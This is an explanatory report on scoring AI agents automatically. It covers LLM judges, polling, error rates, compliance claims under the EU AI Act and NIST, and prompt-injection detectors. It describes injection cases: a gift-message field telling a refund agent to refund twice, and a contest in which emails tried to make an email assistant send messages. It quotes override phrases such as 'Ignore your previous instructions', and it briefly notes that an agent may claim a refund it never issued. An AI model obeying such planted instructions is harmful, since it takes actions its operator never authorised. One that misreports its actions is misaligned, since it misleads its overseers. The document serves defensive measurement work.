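# Automated metrics for the quality and safety of AI agents: what they measure and how to validate them

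## What the metrics score and how a score is produced

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a database search, and using each result to choose the next step. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and process claims. A busy agent produces more work than any team could read, so companies score it automatically. Four scores are especially common. A prompt-injection score rates whether text tries to make the agent follow instructions its operator did not authorise. Context adherence, also called groundedness or faithfulness, measures whether the material given to the model supports everything a response asserts. Tool-selection quality measures whether the agent called the right tools when it needed them, and agent efficiency measures whether it reached the goal without needless steps, questions or cost. Another language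 model usually produces the score, so the score is a prediction with its own error rate, and anyone using it as evidence needs to know how it was produced.

### A refund agent and its records

A hypothetical online shop has a customer-service agent that handles 10,000 sessions a month. The agent can look up an order, check the refund policy, issue a refund, or escalate to a member of staff. Each of these four tools is a named function in the shop's software. The model cannot run a function itself, so it writes a tool call, which is a request with the function's name and arguments. The surrounding software then runs the function and returns the result as text.

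A customer writes that the kettle in order 4471 arrived cracked and that she wants her money back. The agent looks up the order and finds that it was for one kettle, which cost £40 and was delivered twelve days ago. It then checks the shop's policy, which allows refunds for damaged goods within 30 days of delivery. It calls the refund function with the order number and £40, receives a confirmation, and tells the customer that the refund has gone through. Everything from her message to this reply is one turn, and the record of it is a trace. She then asks when the money will arrive, and the agent replies, "Within three working days," without calling any tool. This exchange is a second turn with its own trace, and the two turns make up the session.

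Suppliers divide the record further, into spans. In Splunk's *Custom LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluators*, an LLM span is a single call to the model, and its input is the whole chat history up to that point. A tool span is a single tool call, with the arguments as input and the tool's result as output. The first trace of the kettle session has four LLM spans (three in which the model requests a tool and one in which it writes the reply) and three tool spans.

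The failure rate depends on the unit being scored. The second reply fails on context adherence because nothing the agent retrieved mentions three working days, even though every tool call in the session was correct and the agent took no unnecessary steps. Suppose each of the month's 10,000 sessions has two replies, and 1,000 of those sessions contain exactly one unsupported reply. The failure rate is then 5% of replies or 10% of sessions.

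### The four metrics and who supplies them

Much of the public documentation for these metrics describes one product under two names. Galileo made evaluation software for AI systems until Cisco bought it in 2026. Splunk, which is part of Cisco, announced that the product is now Splunk Agent Observability. Both sets of documentation are useful, but they sometimes differ. Other suppliers offer similar tools. Arize has evaluators for traces and sessions, and Datadog runs custom LLM evaluations on production traces. Databricks supplies judges that return yes or no with a written rationale, but they score only the last entry in a conversation of several turns. In the kettle session, such a judge would catch the three working days but would not score the refund.

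Galileo's *Agentic Metrics* lists the unit each agent metric scores, such as an LLM span for tool-selection quality and a session for efficiency. Splunk's *Prompt Injection* describes an evaluator that scores only the input, so it flags an attempt whether or not the agent obeyed. In Splunk's *Context Adherence*, a response scores near 1 if it contains only information from the context and near 0 if it probably adds to it. Galileo's *Tool Selection Quality* and Splunk's *Tool Selection Quality* both cover the choice of tool and its arguments, but they differ in what they return. In Galileo's *Agent Efficiency*, a session passes if the agent resolved everything the user asked for, concisely, in the fewest steps and without redundant tool calls or questions.

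| Metric | Unit scored | What the scorer receives | Output | Usual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | One input to the model | The user's message or prompt | True or false; some suppliers give a graded score | LLM judge or small classifier |
| Context adherence | One response | The response and the material supplied to the model | 0 to 1 | Polled LLM judge or small language model |
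| Tool-selection quality | One LLM span | The conversation so far, the available tools, the calls the agent made | Share of "yes" verdicts (Galileo); true or false (Splunk) | Polled LLM judge |
| Agent efficiency | One session | The whole conversation with its tool calls | True or false | LLM judge |

"True" is a bad result in the first row and a good result in the last two. There is no standard for which it means, so it is easy to mistake a bad result for a good one in a report, or the reverse.

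### Four ways to compute a score

Code can answer some questions definitively. For example, it can compare two numbers to check whether the shop's agent refunded more than the customer paid. Langfuse's *AI agent evaluation*, a guide from another supplier, lists as typical checks whether a required tool ran, whether the arguments fit their schema and whether the run stayed within a step budget. Such checks take milliseconds and cost nothing per run, whereas a judge takes seconds and requires a paid model call. Code can also test for a successful injection. DataRobot plants a "canary" string in test cases and searches the agent's response for it. The score is 1.0 if the string is absent and 0.0 if it is present, and the result is inconclusive if the case has no canary. The check detects only the string, so an agent that omitted the canary but issued an unauthorised refund would still score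 1.0.

A second method compares the agent's output with a reference answer written beforehand. For the kettle, the reference might be "refund £40 on order 4471", which can be checked by exact match. Free text needs a looser comparison. Older metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that a response shares with the reference, and the software in Splunk's *evaluators* can insert the reference into an LLM judge's prompt. References are hard to get. *ChainPoll* (Friel and Sanyal, 2023), a paper from Galileo, left reference-based metrics out of its comparison because nobody can prepare the right answer to every message a live user might send.

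Small trained classifiers need no reference at scoring time. Engineers train a compact model on labelled examples to output a single label or score, and it then runs cheaply on large volumes. Splunk offers Luna-2, its family of small language models for this purpose, as a cheaper way to compute context adherence. The same metric name can cover two methods, as when Galileo lists "Input Toxicity" next to "Input Toxicity (SLM)", where SLM stands for small language model. The two scorers will make different mistakes, so an error rate measured on one does not apply to the other.

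The LLM judge is the most flexible of the four, because its instructions are written in ordinary prose and it needs no training set. Most of Splunk's ready-made evaluators are LLM-based. Langfuse recommends combining the methods, with code checks on every sampled trace, an LLM judge for questions that depend on meaning, and human review when the automatic scores disagree or confidence is low.

### Inside a judge call

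A judge call consists of one prompt and one reply. Splunk's *LLM-as-a-Judge Prompt Engineering Guide* divides the prompt into a description of the evaluator, the structure of the input, an instruction to reason, and the structure of the output. The customer writes only the description, and Splunk's software adds the rest. The rubric a company has on file is therefore only part of what the model received.

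Suppose the shop wants a verdict on the moment when its agent decided to refund the kettle. The call goes like this:

1. **Rubric.** The prompt gives the judge a role and a goal and defines every permitted answer. *True*: the agent called the tool that the request and the policy required, with correct arguments, or called none when none was needed. *False*: anything else.
2. **Trace.** The software packs the relevant part of the record into the prompt. The input is the chat history, including the order details and the policy text, and the output is the refund call.
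3. **Reasoning.** The judge writes out its steps: the customer reports damage, the policy covers damage for 30 days, delivery was twelve days ago, the amount matches the price.
4. **Verdict.** The judge fills in a fixed field, here *true*, which the software can store and count.

The reasoning has to come before the verdict. Friel and Sanyal criticise an earlier method, G-Eval, for requesting the answer first in some of its prompts, because an answer cannot draw on reasoning written after it. Other research had questioned whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Friel and Sanyal reply that the reasoning is still an argument a reader can check. It seems right to treat it the same way in an audit file, as an argument for the verdict rather than a record of what caused it.

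A small instruction in the judge's prompt can decide whether unclear cases pass or fail. In Splunk's example prompt for detecting personal data, the judge must return *false* whenever the text fails to satisfy the rubric for *true*. Since *false* means the text is clean, unclear cases pass. If the same instruction were added to the tool-selection rubric above, unclear cases would fail.

### Polling the judge

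A language model can give different answers to the same prompt because the software draws each word at random from a probability distribution. ChainPoll, the method in the 2023 paper, uses this variation to produce a score. Friel and Sanyal asked a cheap model to reason in detail and then answer whether a response contained a hallucination. They repeated the question, typically five times, and divided the number of "yes" answers by the total. In the later product, Galileo asks instead whether the documents support the response, so a high score is now good, whereas in the paper it was bad.

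The usual number of polls has since dropped. An older Galileo product used three by default, and Galileo let customers choose up to ten. Splunk's software now also defaults to three for a custom judge, using GPT-4.1-mini. The setting's name, "number of judges", is misleading because it refers to repeated calls to one model with one prompt, not a panel of different models.

Three yes/no answers can contain zero, one, two or three yeses. The average can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and a dashboard that shows 0.667 has received two yeses and a no. A pass mark of 0.7 is then the same rule as a pass mark of 0.95, since both demand all three. The score also moves by luck. If a single call returns "yes" to a given case with probability *q*, the chance of *k* yeses in *n* calls is

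$$P(k)=\binom{n}{k}q^{k}(1-q)^{n-k}.$$

With *q* = 0.8 and three calls, the score is 1 about 51% of the time, 2/3 about 38%, 1/3 about 10% and 0 about 1%. Repeating the poll may well give the same trace a different score.

A score of 2/3 estimates *q*, how often this judge says yes to this case, rather than the chance that the response is good. Galileo's description of the score as an inclination towards yes or no combined with a level of certainty makes the two easy to confuse, but *q* can be high when the right answer is no. Suppose a judge is always right on four-fifths of cases and always wrong on the rest, say because it misapplies the policy on sale items every time. Its votes on each case are unanimous, so every score is 0 or 1, yet one in five scores is wrong. Friel and Sanyal say in a footnote that they do not assume the scores are probabilities, only that a higher score means a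 hallucination is more likely. To find out how often a score of 2/3 is right, someone has to compare the cases that scored 2/3 with human labels.

Polling a judge several times and taking the majority verdict amplifies whatever tendency the judge already has on a given case. With three independent calls, a judge that is right 80% of the time on a case improves to about 90%, while one that is right 30% of the time falls to about 22%. Galileo gives the usual argument for polling, which is that valid arguments all end at the right answer while invalid ones can end anywhere, so the right answer accumulates votes. The idea comes from self-consistency, a technique for mathematics and logic problems, where there are many wrong answers and the errors scatter among them. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so every error that changes the verdict adds a vote for it. The gain from polling can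 also be too small to justify the extra calls. When Galileo tried it on two metrics for retrieved passages, the improvement over a single response was minimal, and the company went back to one call.

Products handle split votes differently. For tool selection, Galileo reports the share of yes votes. Splunk describes the same repeated calls but returns only true or false, and doesn't explain how it turns a split vote into a single result. Both display one written explanation, always from the majority side, so reviewers don't see the reasoning behind the minority vote.

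### Judges that gather their own evidence

More votes from a judge cannot supply a fact that is missing from the prompt. The trace contains the refund tool's confirmation, but checking whether £40 left the shop's account requires the payment records. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents the ordinary judge as a function ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing being evaluated, C is the context supplied with it and ŷ is the verdict. Information outside x and C cannot affect ŷ unless the model already knows it.

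An agentic judge works in a loop. It starts from x, carries out a check, adds the result to its working state, and then either runs another check or gives its verdict. In the kettle example, it might query the payment ledger, or fetch the refund policy again to see whether the text in the trace was current. You et al. use a fairly strict definition, which requires at least one step to obtain evidence, verify something specific, or reassess a judgment in light of another check. ChainPoll does not qualify because it repeats the same overall question and counts votes. Their comparison of five agentic judges on three benchmarks found uneven gains. But those benchmarks mostly test which of two answers people prefer, so being able to open the payment ledger would help a judge little there. The extra checks also cost money and require access to live systems, and the judges in today's compliance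 reports are mostly fixed.

### Counting a metric's errors

However a score arises, a true/false verdict can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. A confusion matrix counts all four against labels that people take to be correct. "Positive" means "flagged as a failure" throughout, and for a detector the failure is an injection. Splunk tested its prompt-injection evaluator, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, on a public dataset of 2,060 prompts. The published rates and class sizes give these counts:

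| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Injection** | 513 (true positives) | 137 (false negatives) | 650 |
| **Clean** | 2 (false positives) | 1,408 (true negatives) | 1,410 |
| **Total** | 515 | 1,545 | 2,060 |

*Sensitivity*, which Splunk's report lists as recall, is the share of true failures that the metric flags (513 of 650, or 78.9%). *Specificity* is the share of good cases that it passes (1,408 of 1,410, or 99.9%). *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are true failures (513 of 515, or 99.6%). The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are failures (650 of 2,060, or 31.6%). Overall accuracy is 93%, even though the detector let through more than a fifth of the attacks.

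Sensitivity is measured only on attacks and specificity only on clean prompts, so a change in the mix of the two does not by itself alter either measure. Precision does depend on the mix. Suppose the shop scores one message in each of its 10,000 sessions, and 100 of those messages (1%) are injections of the same kinds as in the test. The detector would catch about 79 of them and raise about 14 false alarms among the 9,900 clean messages, for a precision of 85%. With only ten injections a month, it would catch about eight and still raise about 14 false alarms, so precision would drop to 36%. The specificity estimate rests on only two false alarms, so the 14 could easily be several times larger.

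Recall can describe either good or bad responses, depending on which class counts as positive. In Splunk's report on context adherence, "true" means that the response was adherent, so the recall for "true" is the share of adherent responses that passed. If failure counts as positive, that figure is the specificity, and the sensitivity is the recall reported for "false".

### Before release, in production, and in the way

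A company can run the same metric at three points, but conditions differ between them, so a result from one may not hold at another. One is offline testing, before a change ships. The shop replays, say, 300 prepared conversations through the new version of its agent, with reference answers where it has them, and holds back the release if the scores drop.

Production monitoring scores real sessions after they happen. There are no reference answers, customers bring requests that nobody prepared for, and cost usually limits scoring to a sample. Judging efficiency on a tenth of the shop's sessions, with three polls each, takes 3,000 judge calls a month. Teams then set alarms on the totals. Splunk's agent-monitoring product flags an agent as having a quality issue when fewer than 80% of the results on a metric pass. That threshold applies to the judge's verdicts, which include its mistakes. If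 the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 90%, an agent that truly failed in 12.5% of sessions would have a pass rate of exactly 80%, because the judge would also fail a tenth of the good sessions.

Live blocking needs a score in time to stop the agent's next step. Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* describes a service that scores each prompt from 1 to 99, where a low score means a likely attack. Customers can use the score in firewall rules. Efficiency can't be used for live blocking, because nobody can tell whether a session took needless steps until it is over, and Galileo lists the metric without support for runtime protection. A false alarm in blocking can deny a customer a legitimate refund, which is more harmful than adding one to a count in monitoring.

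## Turning a requirement into a claim that a metric can test

To use these scores as compliance evidence, a company needs a requirement to compare them with. Auditors and customers are most likely to cite the EU AI Act, two documents from the US standards agency NIST, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and, for banks, US guidance on model risk. None of these specifies a metric or a pass mark for an AI agent, so the company has to write its own claim that a metric can test.

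### What the rules require

| Text | Whom it binds | What it requires or advises |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 9, 12, 15 and 72 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Metrics and thresholds fixed before testing, declared accuracy, logs, monitoring after sale |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework, "Measure" | Nobody (voluntary) | Metrics for the most significant risks, and a check that the metrics work |
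| NIST AI 800-2, draft of January 2026 | Nobody (voluntary) | A stated purpose and a stated uncertainty for benchmark results |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that adopt it or promise it in a contract | A decision on what to measure, how and when, with records |
| US guidance on model risk in banks, April 2026 | Nobody enforceably; excludes generative and agentic AI | Validation of models, including purchased ones |

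The EU AI Act is the only binding law in the table. Its duties in the table apply to providers of high-risk systems, which are AI systems for uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The shop's refund agent is almost certainly not high-risk, but an agent that scores loan applicants is. An amendment of July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

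The amended text on risk management, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires the provider to test the system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. A provider who picks a pass mark after seeing the results has not met that wording. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the instructions for use must declare the system's level and the metrics behind it, so a buyer can hold the provider to the number.

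Article 15 also requires resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses to alter its use or outputs. It lists attacks including poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err, but it doesn't name prompt injection. Prompt injection still seems to fit the general duty, since an attacker who plants instructions in a web page is trying to alter what the agent does. It is harder to tell how much resilience is enough, and Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in how the article treats robustness and cybersecurity.

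The European Commission's *Article 12* requires systems to log events automatically, so that people can spot risky situations and monitor how the system operates. It specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, which leaves open whether an agent's log must hold full traces. But a judge cannot score what the log omits, so anyone planning to use a judge has to choose the metric before deciding what to log. Article 72 covers monitoring after sale and, according to the law firm CMS, requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime and be able to evaluate continuing compliance. A single test before release is therefore not enough to meet this requirement.

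Under the "Measure" function of NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023), an organisation chooses metrics for its most significant risks first, documents the risks it cannot measure, and evaluates whether its metrics are effective. A company that has never compared its LLM judge with human labels has not done this evaluation.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the AI 800-2 draft for developers, deployers and outside evaluators. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, reports that the draft advises evaluators to document what they are measuring and how they will use the result, to note when a benchmark is only a proxy, and to quantify uncertainty. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, built on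 the draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). That document excludes agent evaluations and red-team testing but says that many of its practices also apply to agents. Both documents mainly cover benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), so a company scoring live traffic has to adapt them.

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is a standard for managing AI across an organisation. A certificate shows that the organisation has a process for deciding what to measure and for keeping the results, but not that any particular agent performs well.

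In April, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators, replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the new guidance, and a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, leaving banks to choose controls for such systems through their own risk management. An LLM judge is also generative AI, so the exclusion appears to cover the metric as well as the agent. The OCC, one of the other two regulators, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it plans to request information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

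Laws in California, New York and Illinois instead cover large developers of frontier models. California already requires those developers to publish safety frameworks, and New York will do so from January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). None of the three laws covers a shop that builds a refund agent on another company's model.

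### Writing the claim

A requirement such as "the agent must be accurate" can be tested only after someone defines what counts as inaccurate. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft on testing and validation, therefore builds each assessment from the organisation's own objectives. Commentary on the draft in Corporate Compliance Insights warns that a passing score can create misplaced confidence if nobody asked whether the test covered what the organisation needed to know.

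A testable claim names a failure, a population of cases, a period, a maximum rate and a confidence level. The shop could replace its requirement with two:

1. In March, at most 5% of responses contain an unsupported statement, with 95% confidence.
2. In March, at most 0.1% of the refunds that the agent issues exceed the price paid or fall outside the 30-day limit.

The population of the first claim is every reply the agent sent to a customer, and the promise of "three working days" counts as a failure. The second claim has no confidence level because code can compare every refund with the order records. When the agent issues 3,000 refunds in a month, as it might in March, the claim holds if no more than three are bad.

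The first claim rests on a sample, and the confidence level sets how much evidence it needs. At 95% confidence, the test may clear an agent whose true failure rate exceeds 5% no more than one time in twenty. Suppose reviewers check *n* random responses, make no mistakes and find no failures. An agent failing exactly 5% of the time would produce that clean result with probability 0.95ⁿ, so the shop needs

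$$0.95^{n}\le 0.05,\qquad\text{which gives } n\ge 59.$$

With 58 responses, even a perfect result doesn't support the claim. But 59 is a poor sample size, because an agent with a true failure rate of 2% would produce no failures only about 30% of the time. A larger sample can include some failures and still support the claim.

No rule sets the 5% limit. At 20,000 replies a month, it permits 1,000 unsupported statements, and someone with the authority to accept that number should do so before the test. Article 9 similarly requires providers of high-risk systems to judge the remaining risk acceptable.

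The claim should define its population as carefully as its rate. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) describes NIST AI 800-3, which distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. If the shop's agent passes on 300 prepared conversations, that result is weak evidence of how it performs with March's customers unless the conversations resemble theirs. Exclusions can also distort the result. For example, dropping every session that the agent escalated to staff probably removes many of the hardest ones.

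### Choosing the unit and weighing the errors

The same unsupported replies can amount to 5% of replies or 10% of sessions, so the claim has to specify the unit. A sensible choice is the unit in which the harm occurs, which is a refund when money is wrongly paid and perhaps a session when a customer is misled. Even with the unit fixed, counting replies that state nothing can make the agent look better than it is. If 8,000 of the 20,000 replies only ask a question or say goodbye, 1,000 unsupported replies are 5% of the total but 8.3% of the 12,000 that state anything.

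A rate also treats every failure alike. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that average accuracy cannot distinguish an agent whose failures are mostly harmless from one whose rare failures are irreversible. The researchers tested 14 frontier models, and in transcripts from a customer-service benchmark they found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across the models. The final accuracy scores had not revealed this. Serious failures therefore need their own claim with a lower limit, so the shop's second claim allows 0.1% rather than 5%.

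The shop must then decide which of the metric's own errors is worse. If *p* is the chance that a refund is wrong, *M* the cost of missing a wrong one and *F* the cost of a false alarm, it pays to hold the refund for review when

$$pM>(1-p)F,\qquad\text{that is, when } p>\frac{F}{F+M}.$$

If a wrong refund costs £40 and a needless review costs £4 of staff time, the shop should review any refund with more than a 9% chance of being wrong. If the delay also loses customers, raising the cost of a needless review to £40, the threshold rises to 50%. The shop can't use a polled judge's score as the probability that a refund is wrong.

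For a claim of the form "the failure rate is at most 5%", missed failures are more dangerous than false alarms because they make the agent look better than it is. If the true rate is 8%, a judge that catches 60% of failures and raises no false alarms will report 4.8%. False alarms raise the reported rate, which may block a release but will not by itself make a bad agent pass.

### Code where it can decide, a judge for the rest

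The International Network recommends using LLM judges for items whose answers code cannot verify, and checking the judges against human judgements on a representative sample. *Evaluating AI Agents* (aprilk, 2026), a guide on Microsoft's blog, divides the checks for a refund agent in the same way. Code checks the system for the refund record, because an agent can say it issued a refund when it has not. A judge assesses matters such as tone and the interpretation of policy.

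For the kettle, code can check that order 4471 exists, that delivery was within 30 days, that the refund did not exceed £40 and that nobody had already refunded the order. Code can't easily determine whether "arrived cracked" counts as damage under the policy, so that question goes to the judge. Any refund that fails a code check is a failure regardless of the judge's verdict, so the judge's errors affect only the damage question.

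Code is less useful for detecting unsupported statements. A script can check whether every sum of money and date in a reply appears in the trace, and it would flag "three working days", which does not. But it would also flag the reply if the policy allowed "up to 72 hours, excluding weekends", which means much the same, so a judge is better for handling paraphrase.

Convenience can distort the claim itself, though. The International Network warns that a decision to automate pushes evaluators towards measuring what is easy for a machine to score, rather than what they wanted to know. For example, the shop could easily report the share of refunds with a matching record and call it accuracy.

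### Whether the score measures what its name says

The technical term for this is *construct validity*, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out in 1955 for psychological tests. A construct is a concept that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or, for an agent, accuracy. A test has construct validity to the extent that its score reflects that concept and not something else. NIST observes that many AI evaluations do not "precisely articulate what has been measured", let alone establish that the measurements are valid.

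In *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a paper on AI evaluation, the evaluator first decides whether a claim concerns a criterion, which is an outcome they can measure directly, or a construct, which they cannot. The evaluator then states the claim and looks for evidence that supports it. "Refunds above the price paid" is a criterion because the shop's records show each one, while "accuracy" is a construct. The further a claim goes beyond what the evaluator observed, the weaker its support.

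A metric called Response Relevancy shows how far a name can lead a reader astray. The OECD's *Response Relevancy*, an entry in its online catalogue of AI metrics, describes a high score as a sign that the response fully addresses the question. To compute it, a language model reads the response and writes *N* questions that it might answer, three by default. Software turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the embedding of the original question:

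$$\text{Response Relevancy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(E_{g_i},E_o).$$

Here *E*ₒ represents the customer's question and each *E*_gᵢ represents a generated one. The cosine is near 1 when their meanings are close. The customer asked when her money would arrive. Given the reply "Within three working days", the model might generate "When will the refund arrive?", which would score high. It would probably generate the same question from "Within three months", so that reply would score high too. The metric may fairly measure whether a reply is on topic, but a high score is not evidence that the reply is accurate.

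The shop can test its own metric in a similar way. It could insert an unsupported statement into each of 50 good replies, then make another 50 good replies longer or more polite without adding any facts. A valid score should fall for the first group and not change for the second. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued for both kinds of check in 1959, because a score can respond to the right thing and also to several wrong ones.

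The International Network also advises measuring the components of a construct separately. The shop's two claims cover two components of "accurate", but not everything the word means. If the policy page is out of date, a reply that repeats it is supported but wrong. The compliance file should therefore report "unsupported statements" and "refunds outside the limits", and leave "accuracy" out of the heading.

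### What suppliers say about compliance use

A supplier's recommendation does not establish that a metric is valid for the buyer's purpose. As of May 2026, Microsoft's *Agent evaluators* recommended the Task Adherence evaluator for "validating compliance in regulated environments". This evaluator scores whether an agent followed its rules, procedures and policy constraints. The same page marked it as a preview and said that Microsoft does not recommend previews for production workloads and provides them without a service-level agreement. aprilk's guide suggests using it to check that an agent follows a refund policy. Neither page gives the evaluator's error rate.

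The limits of a ready-made evaluator can matter just as much. Microsoft advises against using its groundedness evaluator and several of its tool-call evaluators when a conversation includes calls to certain tools, such as web search and Azure AI Search. A company could buy an evaluator and then learn that it isn't recommended for use with the tool its agent relies on most for information.

A listing in a public catalogue is even weaker evidence. The OECD states in a disclaimer on its entries that the metrics belong to their authors and are "not vetted or endorsed by the OECD". A supplier that cites such a listing has shown only that the metric is listed.

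Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, a company that buys a model should have someone inside or outside the company validate it, learn what they can about its design, development data and performance, and keep comparing its outputs with real outcomes. The same principles apply even if the vendor withholds code or data as proprietary. The guidance excludes generative AI, but this advice is also sound for an LLM judge.

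## Measuring prompt-injection detection

A successful prompt injection could make both of the shop's claims false, even though neither is about prompt injection. Suppose a customer uses an order's gift-message field to tell any AI assistant to refund the order twice. The agent reads the message when it looks up the order. The shop now needs to measure whether a detector flagged the message, whether the agent obeyed it, and what harm followed.

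### Detection, obedience and harm

Detection, the agent's response and the resulting harm need separate measures because one doesn't determine the others. The detector may miss the gift message, and the agent may ignore it anyway. Or the agent may obey and call the refund function twice, but the payment software may reject the second call. Sensitivity and specificity describe only the detector. The *attack success rate* is the share of attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Harm can be measured by, for example, the pounds wrongly refunded, which the shop can take from its payment records.

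*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports a public contest that recorded the steps separately. Participants wrote emails that tried to make an AI email assistant send a message its user had not requested. In the first phase, about 180,000 submissions reached the assistant unflagged, but 7,200 of them made it call its email tool, and 3,000 produced the right recipient and text. Of the 183,000 flagged submissions, 21,400 produced the right call.

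The defences flagged about half of the submissions that reached the assistant, but 88% of those that would have worked. The first figure is low partly because some participants sent harmless messages to probe the detectors, and because one of the defences was not designed to flag anything. Still, the gap shows that a sensitivity figure should come with a description of the attacks used to measure it, because a detector that misses only weak attacks is more useful than its sensitivity suggests.

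### Which inputs count as injections

The metric that Splunk took over from Galileo uses a broad definition of prompt injection. Splunk's documentation defines it as a malicious input that manipulates a model into unintended actions or harmful outputs, and the first example is "Tell me how to rob a bank". That request is harmful, but it doesn't try to override the operator's instructions. Another example, which begins "Ignore your previous instructions", does. The gift message, by contrast, is an injection even though a refund is an ordinary request.

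The definition of prompt injection affects a detector's score. Suppose a third of the "injections" in a test set are plain requests for harmful information. A detector that catches all of these and half of the real injections has a sensitivity of 67% on the test, but only 50% on real injections. A buyer can check for this by reading a sample of the test prompts and relabelling them under its own definition.

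Splunk describes the scored input as the user's query or prompt, and all its examples are things a user might type. The gift message arrives in a tool result, so the detector may not score it. Before relying on the metric, the shop should put a harmless test instruction in an order record and check whether the detector scores it.

Splunk warns that some messages may also get no score, because a model provider's content filter can block the judge's call when it contains the suspected attack. On Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, for example, the customer has to create a filter that lets such text through. Suppose the filter blocks the judge on 30 of 100 injections and the judge catches 60 of the other 70. If the software leaves out the unscored messages, sensitivity appears to be 86%. If those messages go through to the agent, the detector has stopped only 60% of the injections, and if the software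 treats a blocked call as an alarm, it has stopped 90%. Reports of sensitivity should therefore include the number of missing scores.

### How detectors work

A trained classifier scores text and flags it if the score passes a threshold. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested seven detectors, the simplest of which learned a weight for each word and pair of words from labelled examples. Words such as "disregard", "system" and "tool" raised the score, so a harmless request to explain why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky in a legal research tool scored 0.72 out of 1. Larger classifiers take context into account, but you can't explain their scores by reading a list of weights.

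*PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) has an LLM judge detect injections in steps, rather than asking it outright whether a text contains one. The judge summarises the operator's instructions and the incoming text as short task descriptions, such as "email management" and "send API token". It then labels each incoming task as related or unrelated to the operator's, and reports an injection if any task is unrelated. Rephrasing an attack should not help much, because the task stays the same. But the rule would probably suit the shop badly. It would flag a customer who innocently asks the refund agent how to descale a kettle, and miss the attack in the gift message, because a request for a refund is related to the agent's task.

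The same judge can also perform very differently depending on the model it runs on. On Wang and colleagues' own benchmark, their method flagged 14.5% of benign prompts with GPT-4.1-mini and 0.08% with GPT-5-mini, and missed fewer than 0.1% of attacks with either. GPT-4.1-mini averaged 1.8 seconds per check and GPT-5-mini averaged 13.6 seconds, a long delay when live blocking holds up every message.

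The third kind of detector reads a language model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. TaskTracker, one of the defences in Abdelnabi and colleagues' contest, records the activations before and after the model reads outside data. A simple classifier called a linear probe then scores the difference:

$$\text{score}=\sigma\big(w\cdot(a_{\text{after}}-a_{\text{before}})+b\big).$$

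Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* come from training on labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. A high score suggests that the outside data has changed the task the model is working on. The method needs access to a model's internals, but that model can be different from the one the agent runs on. In the contest, the detector used activations from Microsoft's open Phi models, while the assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

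Abdelnabi and colleagues compared all three kinds of detector on submissions that had made the assistant call its email tool. They also ran the detectors on 1,000 real emails from the energy company Enron, which became public during an investigation.

| Detector | Attacks caught, first phase | Attacks caught, second phase | Enron emails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier (two versions) | 60–68% | 43–49% | 0% |
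| TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 76% | 90% | 4.0% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-4 | 88% | 99.8% | 5.7% |
| LLM judge | 99.4% | 96.5% | 5.0% |
| All combined (any one flags) | 99.8% | Not reported | 10.0% |

The judge raised no false alarms on the organisers' synthetic emails, but it flagged one in twenty real ones, which are longer and full of ordinary instructions, such as requests to send a report. The last row also shows that combining detectors produces more false alarms. If the detectors erred independently, at least one would flag about 14% of the emails. The measured rate is 10%, so their mistakes overlap somewhat. At that rate, if one email in 100 contained an injection, only about 9% of the combination's alarms would be right. The columns may not be exactly comparable, because the organisers used a threshold of 0.99 for the classifier and TaskTracker when counting attacks caught, but the contest's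 own thresholds for the Enron emails.

### From a published test to a month of messages

Splunk's published test, with two false alarms among 1,410 benign prompts, looks much better than the Enron results. At its error rates, about 85% of the shop's alarms would be right if 1% of its 10,000 monthly messages were injections. If π is the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate, the general formula is

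$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}.$$

With the test's sensitivity of 78.9%, the detector catches about 79 of the month's 100 injections and misses 21, whatever the false-alarm rate. The number of benign messages it flags is much less certain:

| False-alarm rate | Source of the rate | Benign messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | Lower end of the 95% interval | 2 | 98% |
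| 0.14% | Splunk's test (2 of 1,410) | 14 | 85% |
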